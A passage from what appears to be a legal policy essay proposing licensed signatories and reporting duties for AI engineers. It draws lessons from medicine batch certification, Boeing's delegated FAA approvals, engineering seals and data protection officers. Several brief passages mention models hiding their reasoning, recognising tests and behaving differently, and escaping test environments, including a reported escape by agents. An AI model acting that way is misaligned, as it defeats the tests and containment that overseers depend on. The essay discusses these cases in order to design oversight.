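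If the worried employees are right, 1% is too low a starting estimate of the chance of danger for the most advanced projects. If the estimate is 10%, a project showing one sign has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and a project showing two has a 90% chance. Refusing after one sign would then stop one harmless project, rather than 11, for each dangerous one, which makes refusal much easier to defend.

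But models that hide their reasoning also make tests less reliable. Suppose the sign now appears in only half of the dangerous projects. If 10% of projects are dangerous, as before, a project without the sign still has about a 6% chance of being dangerous, compared with about 1% when the sign appeared in 90% of dangerous projects. An engineer could then see every test result, find nothing wrong and finish a dangerous run in good faith.

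## Employees whose signature the law requires

Gillum could have delayed the Kansas City hotel by refusing to seal its drawings. Laws in several other fields give employees a similar power by forbidding a product or operation from going ahead until a named, qualified person has signed an approval. The company may be able to dismiss someone who refuses to sign, but it then has to find another person with the same qualifications and duties.

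A legally required signature would seem to let an AI engineer stop a training run that a colleague could otherwise finish without her. But only some employees who hold such a signature use it to stop things, and others mostly approve what they review.

### Medicines and the qualified person

The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001) requires every medicine manufacturer to have at least one "qualified person" at its disposal, typically a pharmacist or chemist on its staff. Before the manufacturer sells a batch in the EU, this person must certify in a register that the company made and checked the batch in line with the law and with the medicine's marketing authorisation, the regulator's permission to sell it. Inspectors can read the register for at least five years.

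The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), which explains certification, forbids a company to sell, supply or export a batch before a qualified person has certified it. Until then the batch must stay at the factory or travel under quarantine to an approved site. If the qualified person refuses, her manager cannot sign in her place unless he is also a qualified person. The company cannot bring in an outsider to sign either, because only a qualified person of the manufacturer or importer named in the marketing authorisation may certify the batch.

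A large manufacturer may employ several qualified persons, so if one refuses to sign, it could ask another. It could also dismiss the one who refused, but Article 46 of the Directive requires it to tell the regulator immediately if it replaces a qualified person unexpectedly. A sudden dismissal therefore attracts the regulator's attention, which the company would want to avoid.

Annex 16 also deals with knowledge divided between sites. Ingredients may come from one country and tablets from another, so the qualified person must have records of the whole supply chain, audit reports on each site and the results of any investigation into the batch. She can rely on qualified persons at other sites for their part of the work, but all of them must formally agree a document setting out who is responsible for what, which Duncan and the steel fabricator did not have in Kansas City.

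The standard she applies is mostly written down. If the registered specification says that a tablet must contain at least 95% of the dose on the label, a tablet with 88% fails, even if her manager disagrees. She has some discretion when something unexpected happens during manufacture, and may still certify the batch if it meets its specifications and the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible according to a risk assessment.

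The Directive does not protect her from dismissal. According to the consultancy NSF-DBA, the Commission left her position in the company and her independence from the head of production out of its planned revision of Annex 16 because these questions did not directly concern certification. Her power comes almost entirely from the company's need for her signature.

National authorities can discipline a qualified person who fails in her duties, under administrative rules or a professional code. European Union law also lets them suspend her as soon as proceedings begin. In Britain, which kept the system after leaving the EU, the Royal Society of Biology's *QP Code of Practice 2025* (2025) tells qualified persons to carry indemnity insurance. It also gives them an unusually clear duty to refuse to certify types of product that they lack the experience or knowledge to judge.

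There is little public evidence on how often qualified persons refuse, since a rejected batch never reaches a patient and companies have no reason to publicize it. The *European QP Association Survey on the Certification of Batches with GMP Issues* went to almost 1,800 members, of whom 413 replied. Of the respondents, 44% said they would be prepared to certify a batch to avoid a shortage when inspectors had declared one site in its supply chain non-compliant with manufacturing rules.

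That answer doesn't necessarily mean they are weak gatekeepers, because patients who need a critical medicine may be better off with a batch from an imperfect factory than with none. But it suggests that a signer can feel pressure from the people who depend on the product as well as from her employer. Someone who had to approve an AI model used in hospitals would feel the same pressure.

### Boeing employees who sign for the regulator

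The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets some manufacturers approve parts of their own work. Since 2009 Boeing has had an Organization Designation Authorization, under which selected employees act for the FAA. More than 1,000 of them inspect aircraft, approve designs and witness tests. If one of these employees refuses an approval, Boeing needs it from another of them or from the FAA itself.

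The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, showed how this can fail. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, one of Boeing's authorised representatives, as these employees were also known, raised concerns inside the company in 2016 about faulty sensor data and about MCAS activating repeatedly. Both problems contributed to the crashes. Colleagues dismissed some of his concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly, and he did not pass them on to the FAA.

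In another episode, beginning in 2013, Boeing planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing function of the aircraft. Calling it new could have brought tougher certification and more pilot training. An authorised representative agreed with the plan. In both cases, an employee who was supposed to represent the FAA knew something important and did not tell the agency.

Boeing had evidence of the pressure on these employees. More than 520 of them took part in an internal survey in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. The committee reports that 39%, or about 200 people, believed they had experienced undue pressure, and that 80% of those had experienced it more than once. Boeing's chief executive later pointed out that 97% of respondents understood how to report such pressure. But the leaders of the House Transportation Committee wrote in a letter that 29% were worried about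 what would happen to them if they did.

Federal regulations already required Boeing to prevent this. A company must give unit members enough authority to do their work and protect them from conflicting duties and other interference (eCFR). In 2020 the FAA sent Boeing two penalty notices, and Claims Journal (2020) reported allegations that at least four managers had pressured unit members at the South Carolina factory or interfered with their work. AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025) puts the fine that followed in 2021 at $1.2 million, a small fraction of the price of one airliner.

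In December 2020, Congress made it unlawful for a supervisor at a manufacturer of large airliners to interfere with a unit member's work. A supervisor who does so may personally face a civil penalty under the US Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020). Interference includes threats, harassment and assigning the member duties that conflict with her work for the FAA. She must report any interference to a designated company office, which must investigate and tell the FAA. The same reform guaranteed free communication between unit members and the agency, according to the FAA's *N 8100.19*.

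This law penalizes the manager who applies pressure, while most proposals for personal liability would penalize the engineer who gives in to it. Penalizing the manager makes more sense if the engineer already wants to refuse.

Congress also ordered a review by an independent panel, whose members came from NASA, unions, airlines, universities, other manufacturers and the FAA. The panel interviewed more than 250 people for the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, finished in 2024. Boeing had moved unit members into a separate reporting structure, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still affect members' pay and layoff ranking. Some engineers had hardly met their new supervisors and in practice still answered to the old ones. Others said their managers had treated them differently or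 changed their assignments after they raised concerns.

FAA staff also told the panel that FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled a unit member and the FAA team overseeing her, without consulting either. A signer who resists her employer can still be overruled if the company persuades someone more senior at the regulator.

Pressure continued after the reform. The FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one, a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had found did not comply, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The Department of Transportation's inspector general and whistleblowers have also reported undue pressure, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee.

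The most favourable evidence is also the most recent. An airworthiness certificate is the final approval for a finished aircraft. The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, alternating weeks with the agency. Over eight months the two produced comparable findings about production quality, so the FAA (2026) returned the whole task to Boeing from 20 July 2026.

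Alternating weeks allow a fairly good comparison because the same factories were building the same aircraft throughout. The results suggest that employees can inspect about as strictly as a regulator when the regulator checks the same production line a week later. They are weaker evidence about a dispute like the one over MCAS, in which an honest signer would have had to insist on redesigning an aircraft that Boeing was in a hurry to sell.

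### The engineer's seal and the industrial exemption

American states license engineers, and a licensed engineer must sign and seal certain plans before anyone may build from them. In California the rule covers civil engineering plans, such as those for bridges. The engineer must have been in responsible charge of the work, meaning she directed it or prepared it herself. She should therefore know what is in the plans, though state boards regularly discipline engineers for "plan stamping", or sealing drawings they barely looked at.

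A licensed engineer is much easier to replace than a qualified person. If she refuses to sign, the client can take the project to any other engineer with the right licence, and nobody has to tell the state why. She also has no special protection from dismissal. She can lose her licence, as Gillum and Duncan did, and clients or injured people may sue her for malpractice.

Most engineers who design manufactured products never need a seal. Section 6747 of California's Business and Professions Code exempts engineering work by manufacturing, research and development, and other industrial corporations on their own products, systems or services, unless it is civil engineering. Many other states have a similar industrial exemption. A car company's employee can therefore design brakes without the licence that a consultant needs to design a footbridge.

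Defenders of the exemption usually argue that a manufacturer is liable for its products and often has a specialist regulator, so requiring a state licence for each designer would add cost without adding much safety. A manufacturer also tests prototypes before selling thousands of copies, whereas a bridge designer usually has to get a single structure right. The argument from testing is weaker when testing the product is itself dangerous or unreliable.

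The exemption matters for AI because an AI developer looks much like the companies it covers, in that it does research and development and its engineers work on its own products. If California added AI engineering to its licensed branches but kept the exemption, consultants who adapt models for clients would need a licence, while the staff who train the largest models would not.

Massachusetts narrowed its exemption after an accident. On 13 September 2018, contractors for Columbia Gas were replacing an old cast-iron gas main in the Merrimack Valley, north of Boston. The sensors that controlled the network's pressure were still connected to the old main. When the pressure in that main fell, the control valves opened and let far too much gas into homes. The fires and explosions killed one person and sent more than 20 to hospital.

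The National Transportation Safety Board found that no licensed professional engineer had reviewed the plans, because Massachusetts exempted public utilities. It recommended ending the exemption, and by the end of the year the state passed a law requiring a professional engineer's approval for gas work that could endanger the public. A seal would have made one person answerable for the whole plan, including the sensors, but as the Hyatt collapse showed, it would not have guaranteed a proper check.

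### Data protection officers can advise but not veto

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public authorities, and companies whose core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data, to appoint a data protection officer. She advises the organisation on the law, monitors whether it complies and deals with the regulator. The organisation must ask for her advice when it assesses a risky new use of personal data, but unlike the rules on medicines, the GDPR does not require the employee's approval.

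Under Article 38 of the GDPR, a company must give its data protection officer the resources she needs and access to personal data and to everything the company does with it. Nobody may instruct her on how to do her job, she reports directly to the highest level of management, and the company may not dismiss or penalise her for performing her tasks. If the company breaks these rules, the regulator can fine it up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR does not make her personally liable when the company ignores her advice and breaks the law.

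Germany goes further and allows companies that must have a data protection officer to dismiss her only for a serious reason. In 2018 the engineering company Leistritz dismissed its officer in a reorganisation and planned to outsource the role. In the resulting case, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that countries may give officers this extra protection, as long as it does not keep someone in the post who can no longer do the job properly.

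Companies can still weaken the role by giving it to someone with a conflict of interest. In 2020 the Belgian regulator fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran the departments for compliance, risk and audit, and so had to monitor her own decisions. In January 2024 the European Data Protection Board published a review based on more than 17,000 replies from organisations and officers. Many officers had the knowledge they needed, but some had too few resources or seldom reported to top management.

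An officer who objects to a project can put her advice in writing, and EU guidance recommends that a company record its reasons if it rejects that advice. This written record makes it harder for managers to claim ignorance later. In the most serious cases, the company must consult the regulator before it starts the project. The officer can help bring about a ban on using the data, but the regulator decides whether to impose one.

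| | Qualified person | Boeing unit member | Engineer with a seal | Data protection officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What needs her signature | Each batch of medicine | Designs, tests and finished aircraft | Plans for bridges and similar works, but few manufactured products | Nothing; the company must only ask her advice |
| Who may sign instead | Another qualified person of the named manufacturer or importer | Another unit member or the FAA | Any engineer with the right licence | Managers decide |
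| What she may see | Production, test, audit and supply records | The work she is approving; she may talk freely to the FAA | The work she directs | All the company's uses of personal data |
| What protects her job | Nothing specific, but the regulator learns of an unexpected replacement | Penalties for supervisors who interfere | Nothing specific | A ban on dismissing or penalising her for doing her job |
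| What she risks | Suspension and professional discipline | Removal from the unit | Loss of licence and malpractice suits | Little; fines fall on the company |
| Record | Few figures on refusals; 44% would certify some doubtful batches to avoid a shortage | Widespread pressure in 2016; findings similar to the FAA's in 2025–26 | Sealed but unchecked plans at the Hyatt; no seal in the Merrimack Valley | Wide access, but uneven resources and independence |

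### What separates refusing from approving

Job protection alone does not give an employee the power to stop anything. The data protection officer has the most protection of the four but no veto. The qualified person can hold back any batch despite having little protection. Boeing's experience shows that a veto is not enough either if the people who set the signer's pay want her to approve.

The cost of a refusal to the company probably explains much of the difference. Suppose a drug company sells 500 batches of equal value in a year. Rejecting one costs it 0.2% of its sales, and the next batch may be fine. If an AI developer releases two major models a year, rejecting one could block half of that year's new products. The person who signs for the model would face far more pressure, even with the same legal powers.

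Unit members at Boeing make decisions about both individual aircraft and designs. Holding back one aircraft delays one delivery, whereas redesigning MCAS would have delayed the whole programme. The FAA's encouraging results concern individual aircraft, and the worst known failures concern the design. This suggests that members can refuse more effectively when a refusal disrupts the company less, although a Boeing employee also pressured a member over a single 737 MAX. The pattern fits the evidence that general counsel can restrain executives' share trades, since blocking a trade also causes the company little disruption.

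A written limit also helps, because a qualified person can show her manager a number that the tablets have failed to reach, and any other qualified person would see the same one. The authorised representative who worried about MCAS had to argue instead that pilots might not cope with it, and his colleagues could disagree.

Finally, a signer is in a stronger position if the regulator will act when the company bypasses her. The FAA could take back the job of issuing certificates, which hurt Boeing more than a $1.2 million fine. When FAA managers sided with Boeing against a unit member, they taught her colleagues that refusing was pointless.

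### Does any AI law require a signature?

The AI laws in force in California and the EU in December 2026 place their duties on the company, as does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January. None of them requires a named individual's approval before the company trains or releases a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time.

The EU's AI Act does require a signature for some other products, namely "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. A company that sells one must draw up a declaration that it meets the Act's requirements, signed on the company's behalf by a person whose name and position are given. The company can choose anyone to sign, and the signer needs no qualification or independence. A general-purpose model does not need such a declaration merely because it is powerful. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models calls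 for companies to allocate responsibility for severe risks among their managers and staff, but does not give any one person a veto.

Some companies have come closer in their own safety frameworks. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group of safety advisers makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. In both companies, the people who approve a release also run the business or helped to found it. A qualified person may be equally loyal to her employer, but she can lose her professional standing, and a regulator inspects her register.

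California's SB 53 could give legal force to a company's promise that a named officer must approve every release. If a large developer put that promise in its framework, releasing a model without the officer's approval would break the law and could bring a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company could remove the promise by publishing a new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days of making it.

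### What an AI release signatory would certify

A legislator who wanted to require a signature for frontier models could borrow from all four cases. Each developer would appoint a release signatory, register her with a regulator and need her certificate before putting a model into use. This would involve a few dozen people at most, unlike Sharma's plan to license everyone who builds commercial AI.

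An engineer whose signature the law requires should not have to certify that the model is safe. Nobody knows how to establish that for the most advanced models, so she would either refuse every time or sign something she could not know to be true. The qualified person who signs for a batch of medicine certifies that the company made and checked it as it was supposed to, not that it will harm nobody.

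The AI version could be a list of facts she can check. She would state that the company ran every required test on the final model, not an earlier version, and that she has seen all the results, including those from tests stopped early. She would also state that the model stayed within the limits for each listed danger, that the promised safeguards are switched on, and that the company has recorded and explained every departure from its procedures. She could then lose her registration for a false statement on any of these points, as Duncan lost his licence for his assurance about the walkways.

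A regulator approves a medicine's specification before the factory makes the batch, but an AI developer writes its own framework and might relax the limits in it after seeing disappointing results. A simple remedy would be for the developer to file the limits with the regulator before testing begins and apply any later change only to the next model. It would be better if the regulator also approved the limits, but the regulator would then need experts who understood the tests.

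Even a clear limit takes work to certify. Suppose the limit is that the model escapes a secure test environment in fewer than 1% of attempts. A model that escapes exactly 1% of the time would exceed that limit, but it would still have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of making 100 attempts without an escape. The signatory would need to see about 300 attempts without an escape to cut that chance to 5%. These figures also hold only if the model behaves as it would in real use, and a model that recognises the test may not.

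Her access would have to be at least as good as a data protection officer's. For the model that finds software flaws, she would need to hear from everyone who had seen a warning sign. She could let a colleague certify the security of the computers, but only under a written agreement that left no gap between their responsibilities.

The power to hold back a release comes too late for the engineer with the dangerous training run. Unlike a quarantined batch of tablets, a model can cause harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped from a testing environment in July. A second certificate could therefore cover training. Developers save copies of a model during training, so staff could test a copy when the run was a quarter, half and three-quarters finished. The run would have to stop if the signatory had not certified the results within, say, five days. Most runs would then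 continue without a pause, and a refusal at the halfway point would save half the computing cost.

Smaller decisions would also make refusing easier. The engineer could certify use by 1,000 outside testers, then by 100,000 customers and then by everyone, instead of certifying one worldwide launch. Refusing the second step would disappoint the company, but it would not cancel the product.

### How a developer might avoid her

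If the law requires an engineer's signed certificate only for release, a developer could most easily avoid it by keeping the model in-house. The developer could use the model to write code and do research, and sell only weaker models based on what it had learned. The law could close this gap by requiring the certificate for any use beyond testing, inside or outside the company. It would have to define testing narrowly, because a company could otherwise describe a year of useful work as an experiment.

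The company could also try to avoid certification by calling a new model an update, much as Boeing planned to present MCAS as part of an existing function. AI developers change their models often, and requiring a full certificate for every small correction would be excessive. The law could require one whenever the new version passes a listed capability test that the old version failed, or whenever additional training exceeds a set share of the original computation. If the threshold were 10%, a company could stay below it by making several changes of 9% each, so the law would have to count them together.

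Moving abroad would be harder to prevent. The EU's rules on medicines apply to imports as well as to local production, and Annex 16 also covers batches made for export. A law on AI could likewise cover any model that was trained in the country or that people there can use. A developer could still avoid such a law by training a model abroad and using it only there. It would lose its local customers, which may deter a company that depends on subscriptions but not one that mainly wants the model for its own research.

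The company could also replace an engineer who refuses to sign. Making signatories hard to find would not help much. Even if only one qualified person in five were willing to certify a doubtful model, a developer that asked them in turn would need to ask only five on average. The search would delay the release by some weeks, and a company racing its competitors could avoid that delay by keeping a deputy ready who is willing to sign.

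The better protection is to make the first refusal hard to hide. The company would have to send the engineer's written reasons to the regulator within a day or two, and give them to any successor. The successor could still sign, but would have to answer each reason in writing. The model would stay out of use for perhaps 30 days while the regulator decided whether to intervene. The company could dismiss her only for a serious reason, as under Germany's rule on data protection officers, and a manager who pressured her would face a personal penalty, as at Boeing. She should also receive her whole salary in cash rather than shares.

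These measures would reduce what she stood to lose by refusing, even if she were no braver than the unit members at Boeing. They would also send her reasons to someone who could stop the model even after her successor had signed.

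## What happens when the same engineer owes both duties

A release signatory who had to send a regulator her reasons for refusing would have both a duty to refuse and a duty to report. Legislators could also give both duties to ordinary engineers. Each duty can make the other more effective, but fulfilling one can also make the other harder to fulfill.

Suppose the engineer with the dangerous training run refuses to continue and resigns with six weeks of training left. If the run is dangerous, each week's tests have a 30% chance of producing conclusive evidence, so by leaving she gives up an 88% chance (1 − 0.7^6) of seeing that evidence and passing it on. If she stays at the company and refuses only to work on this run, she may keep her access, though her manager can still shut her out of the results.

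If she reports the danger and carries on working, she keeps her access but may finish the model before the regulator decides.

A report can also stop the company from quietly replacing an engineer who refuses to finish a training run. Suppose pausing the run for more tests would cost $50 million, and a ban on the finished model would cost $500 million. If nobody has reported the run, her manager might put the chance of a ban at 2%. The expected loss from a ban is then $10 million, which is less than the cost of pausing, so he gives the work to a colleague. Once a regulator has her report, he might put the chance at 20%. The expected loss is then $100 million, so pausing is cheaper no matter who would have finished the run.

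A refusal can make a report more believable, because the engineer risked her job by refusing. Suppose a regulator receives 100 reports, ten of them about dangerous runs. Half of the engineers who reported dangerous runs also refused to continue, as did 5% of those who reported harmless ones. About 53% of the reports from engineers who refused would then concern dangerous runs. A duty to refuse could weaken this signal, because engineers might refuse mainly to avoid punishment. If 90% of those on dangerous runs and 60% of those on harmless ones refused, the share would fall to about 14%.

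### Immunity for engineers who report

An engineer who reports and keeps working needs to know whether the report will protect her if the model later causes harm. Tuch examines the same problem for financial gatekeepers under the Gadinis and Mangels proposal, which would keep their existing liability and add a duty to report suspicions. Gatekeepers who reported would gain immunity from legal actions "arising out of the information they provide", as long as they continued to act in good faith. Tuch argues that the proposal's effect depends on how broadly courts would read that immunity.

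His example is an underwriter that suspects fraud early in a share sale and tells the regulator. The sale goes ahead, the fraud comes to light and investors sue. If the immunity is narrow, the underwriter still has to show that it investigated properly. Its report could even count against it, because a court could treat its suspicions as "red flags" that called for a more thorough investigation. If the immunity is broad, the report protects the underwriter from the investors' claims, so it has less reason to keep investigating once it has reported.

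Under a narrow immunity, victims could use the engineer's report to prove that she knew of the danger when she finished the run. Suppose this raised the chance that a court would hold her liable after an accident from 10% to 50%. With a 2% chance of an accident and $5 million to lose, reporting would add $40,000 to her expected liability. If the regulator caught one in twenty engineers who stayed silent, the fine for silence would have to exceed $800,000 to outweigh that. She might prefer to mention her worry in conversation and put nothing in writing. But if she did report, she would have a strong reason to run more tests or stop work, since she could no longer claim ignorance.

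A broad immunity would let the engineer report in the second week and finish the run without fear of being sued, even if the fourth week's results were much worse. Her manager might encourage her to file a report for that reason.

Legislators could reduce this problem by defining good faith. They could require an engineer who has reported to keep running the scheduled tests, send the regulator any new results and obey an order to stop. If she hid the fourth week's results, she would lose her protection.

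Auditors already have a narrow immunity. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act bars private lawsuits over "any finding, conclusion, or statement" in the reports it requires auditors to send to the SEC, but investors can still sue over a careless audit. Cunningham cites a broader proposal by David McGowan, which would give immunity to securities lawyers who are first to report violations to the authorities. If four engineers had seen the same test results, such a rule would encourage a quick report but give the other three less reason to add what they knew.

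Broad immunity from damages would probably weaken deterrence less for engineers than for underwriters. An underwriter can pay large damages, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a serious reason to investigate. The engineer's expected damages were only a twentieth of what she stood to lose by refusing, and her company would remain liable for the harm. Legislators could therefore give engineers who report a danger immunity from damages, and forbid anyone to use the report against them, without losing much deterrence. Protecting their licences as well would be a mistake, because a licensing board needs to be able to punish an engineer who reports a danger and then skips the remaining tests.

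### Which duty comes first in other professions

The *Code of Ethics for Engineers* from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States requires an engineer whose judgement is overruled "under circumstances that endanger life or property" to notify her employer and any other appropriate authority. That clause does not require her to stop work, but a stricter one covers plans that do not conform to engineering standards. She must not complete, sign or seal them, and if her employer insists, she must "notify the proper authorities and withdraw from further service on the project".

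An AI engineer would usually fall under the weaker clause, because the profession has no agreed standard for a half-trained model. She would have to report the danger but could continue the training run. The code's confidentiality clauses could make her hesitate to report it. One lets engineers reveal information when the law or the code authorises it, but another forbids them to disclose an employer's technical processes without consent and does not repeat the exception.

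American securities lawyers must report on much weaker evidence than would oblige them to stop helping a client. The SEC's rules require a lawyer to report up the ladder once she has "evidence of a material violation". The duty to refuse comes from the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states had adopted in some form by 2003. These forbid a lawyer to assist conduct that she "knows is criminal or fraudulent", according to *The Ethical Obligation of Transactional Lawyers to Act as Gatekeepers* (Campbell and Gaetke, 2003). Campbell and Gaetke think the model rules give lawyers too much latitude to help managers misbehave. Still, a lower threshold for reporting than for refusing suits an engineer whose evidence builds up gradually, since she could report on suspicion and refuse only when she had stronger grounds.

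The SEC's rules allow lawyers to report to it but don't require them to, and in some places the profession's rules forbid it. In *Conflicted Counselors*, Pacella counted 18 states, and Washington, D.C., that did not permit the same outside reports as the SEC's rules. If a statute gave an engineer a right to report, that right could similarly conflict with her confidentiality agreement unless the statute expressly overrode the agreement.

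The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003) sets out the "noisy withdrawal" rule, which the SEC never adopted and which would have combined the two duties. It would have applied when a lawyer had reported inside the company without getting an appropriate response, and reasonably believed that a violation likely to cause substantial financial injury was continuing or about to begin. The rule would have required outside lawyers to withdraw "forthwith", tell the SEC within one business day, and disown any document they had helped prepare that might be materially misleading. In-house lawyers would also have had to disown such documents, but not to resign. The company's chief legal officer would have had to tell any replacement lawyer why the previous one had withdrawn.

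After most commenters asked for more time, the SEC offered an alternative to noisy withdrawal. An in-house lawyer would have to "cease forthwith any participation or assistance in any matter concerning the violation" and notify the company in writing. The company would then have two business days to disclose her notice publicly. If it did not, she could tell the SEC herself. The SEC's *Final Rule* (2003) left out noisy withdrawal while the agency continued to consider it. In February 2025, the SEC still described the rule as requiring reports up the ladder.

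The alternative would suit an AI engineer better than the original. She would stop work on the dangerous run but keep her job, and the company would have to report her refusal. For AI, the report should probably go to a regulator in confidence, because a public notice could reveal a security weakness before anyone had fixed it.

Auditors have the most exact timetable. Under Section 10A, an auditor that finds a probable illegal act must tell the client's managers and make sure that the audit committee, the directors who oversee the accounts, knows about it. If the act materially affects the accounts, managers have not put it right, and the auditor expects to resign or give a non-standard opinion as a result, the auditor must report to the board. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor may resign from the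 engagement or stay, but either way it must send its own report to the SEC within another business day.

Auditors seldom reach the last step. The SEC's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025) puts the number of these reports at fewer than ten a year. GAO's *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review for Congress, followed up on the first 29 reports. Eight had led to SEC action against the company, ten were under investigation, and the SEC had closed the other 11 without formal action. The accountants' professional body told GAO that reports were rare most likely because companies usually fixed the problem once the auditor raised it.

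That explanation comes from the profession itself, and some auditors clearly failed to report. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for staying silent, about one for every four reports it had received. Five of the six settled cases ended in suspensions of one to ten years.

### Whether colleagues would stop confiding in safety staff

Safety staff learn a good deal from informal conversations. A colleague may admit that his team cut a test short, or that he does not trust a result. If he knows that the safety engineer must report such remarks to a regulator, he may keep quiet, and the company may lose the chance to fix the problem early.

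Lawyers made this objection to noisy withdrawal. Several who wrote to the SEC predicted that clients would exclude lawyers from meetings where they might learn of a violation. The American Bar Association warned of "driving a wedge into the attorney-client relationship". Kraakman had the same worry about gatekeepers in general, and Hamermesh about general counsel. These predictions come from people who know the work well, but many of the lawyers had an interest in avoiding the duty.

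Gutter (2011), in *Whistleblowers Under the Dodd-Frank Act and Their Impact on Gatekeepers*, made the related prediction that paying whistleblowers would weaken gatekeepers such as accountants and lawyers and leave the market more exposed to fraud. Wiedman and Zhu found that securities fraud became less likely after the Act, which is evidence against that prediction, but they did not measure how openly colleagues talked to each other.

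Employees don't seem to abandon internal channels when they can report outside the company. A survey that Pacella cites found that only 2% of whistleblowers had reported solely outside their company. But that figure covers only people who had decided to speak, and the objection concerns the colleague who says nothing to anyone.

A duty to report outside the company may also give companies a reason to build better internal channels. The proposed noisy withdrawal rule exempted lawyers who reported to a special legal compliance committee, whose members could not be company employees. A company could have avoided noisy withdrawals by setting up such a committee. Without that incentive, few companies have done so. The SEC estimated in December 2024 that about 346 of 11,484 companies, or 3%, had one or would create one.

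Some loss of candour may be acceptable if managers take the remaining warnings more seriously. Suppose colleagues now tell safety staff about 80% of the problems they notice, and managers fix 40% of those, so the company fixes 32% of the problems colleagues notice. If the threat of an outside report led managers to fix 70% of the problems safety staff raised with them, the share colleagues report could fall to about 46% before the company fixed fewer problems than it does now. If managers fixed only 50%, that share could fall only to 64%.

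The objection is weaker for AI developers than for law firms in one respect. A lawyer often depends on what the client chooses to tell her, whereas much of the evidence about a model is in test results and logs. Legislators could limit the reporting duty to those records and leave safety staff free to keep a colleague's doubts confidential. An engineer who heard over lunch that a test had ended early could then look up the test and report what the record showed.

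### Three workable sequences

The best order depends mainly on whether the model could do harm while the regulator is deciding. Suppose a dangerous run has a 0.1% chance each day of causing $10 billion of harm, so each day costs the public $10 million on average. Suppose also that pausing the run costs the company $2 million a day. The table uses the earlier estimates of how likely a project is to be dangerous after one or two warning signs.

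| Engineer's evidence | Chance that the run is dangerous | Expected harm from one more day | Better sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 8% | $0.8 million | Report, then pause if the regulator orders it |
| Two signs | 45% | $4.5 million | Pause, then report |
| Two signs, but the model can do no harm before release | 45% | None | Report only |

Reporting before pausing makes sense when the evidence is weak and another test could settle the question. The engineer keeps working and testing while the regulator has a short period, perhaps five days, to decide whether to stop the run. The regulator must be able to act that quickly, and the engineer needs immunity for work she does in the meantime. If the regulator orders a pause, it should also decide when work resumes, because the company has already shown that it wants to continue. The order should lapse after a fixed time unless the regulator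 gives written reasons for extending it, so that a weak suspicion does not lead to a permanent ban.

When the model could cause harm during training, for instance by breaking out of its test environment, the engineer should be able to pause the run first and report afterward. She would have one business day to report, the same deadline auditors already face. This works only if her refusal stops the run, so the law would have to forbid anyone else to continue it in the meantime. She would also need protection from dismissal. To prevent needless pauses, the law could limit this power to listed events, such as a failed containment test.

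The regulator could decide when that work resumes, after the company proposes a remedy, repeats the failed test and sends in the results. The SEC has done something similar with auditors' reports. According to GAO, the SEC took no formal action in some cases after companies made changes it found satisfactory. The engineer should not decide, because the ability to extend a pause indefinitely would give her the kind of power that worried the court in Grace Pierce's case. Her manager should not decide either, since he could lift the pause within the hour. If the regulator missed its deadline in the two-sign example, the run should stay paused, because each extra day of training would harm the public more than the pause harmed the company.

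An engineer should report without refusing to work if the danger would arise after release, or if she is so easy to replace that refusing would only deprive the regulator of a source. Training then continues, so nobody has to decide when to restart it. But the regulator has to reply before the model is used, even inside the company, and the company should have to hold the model back until the regulator replies.
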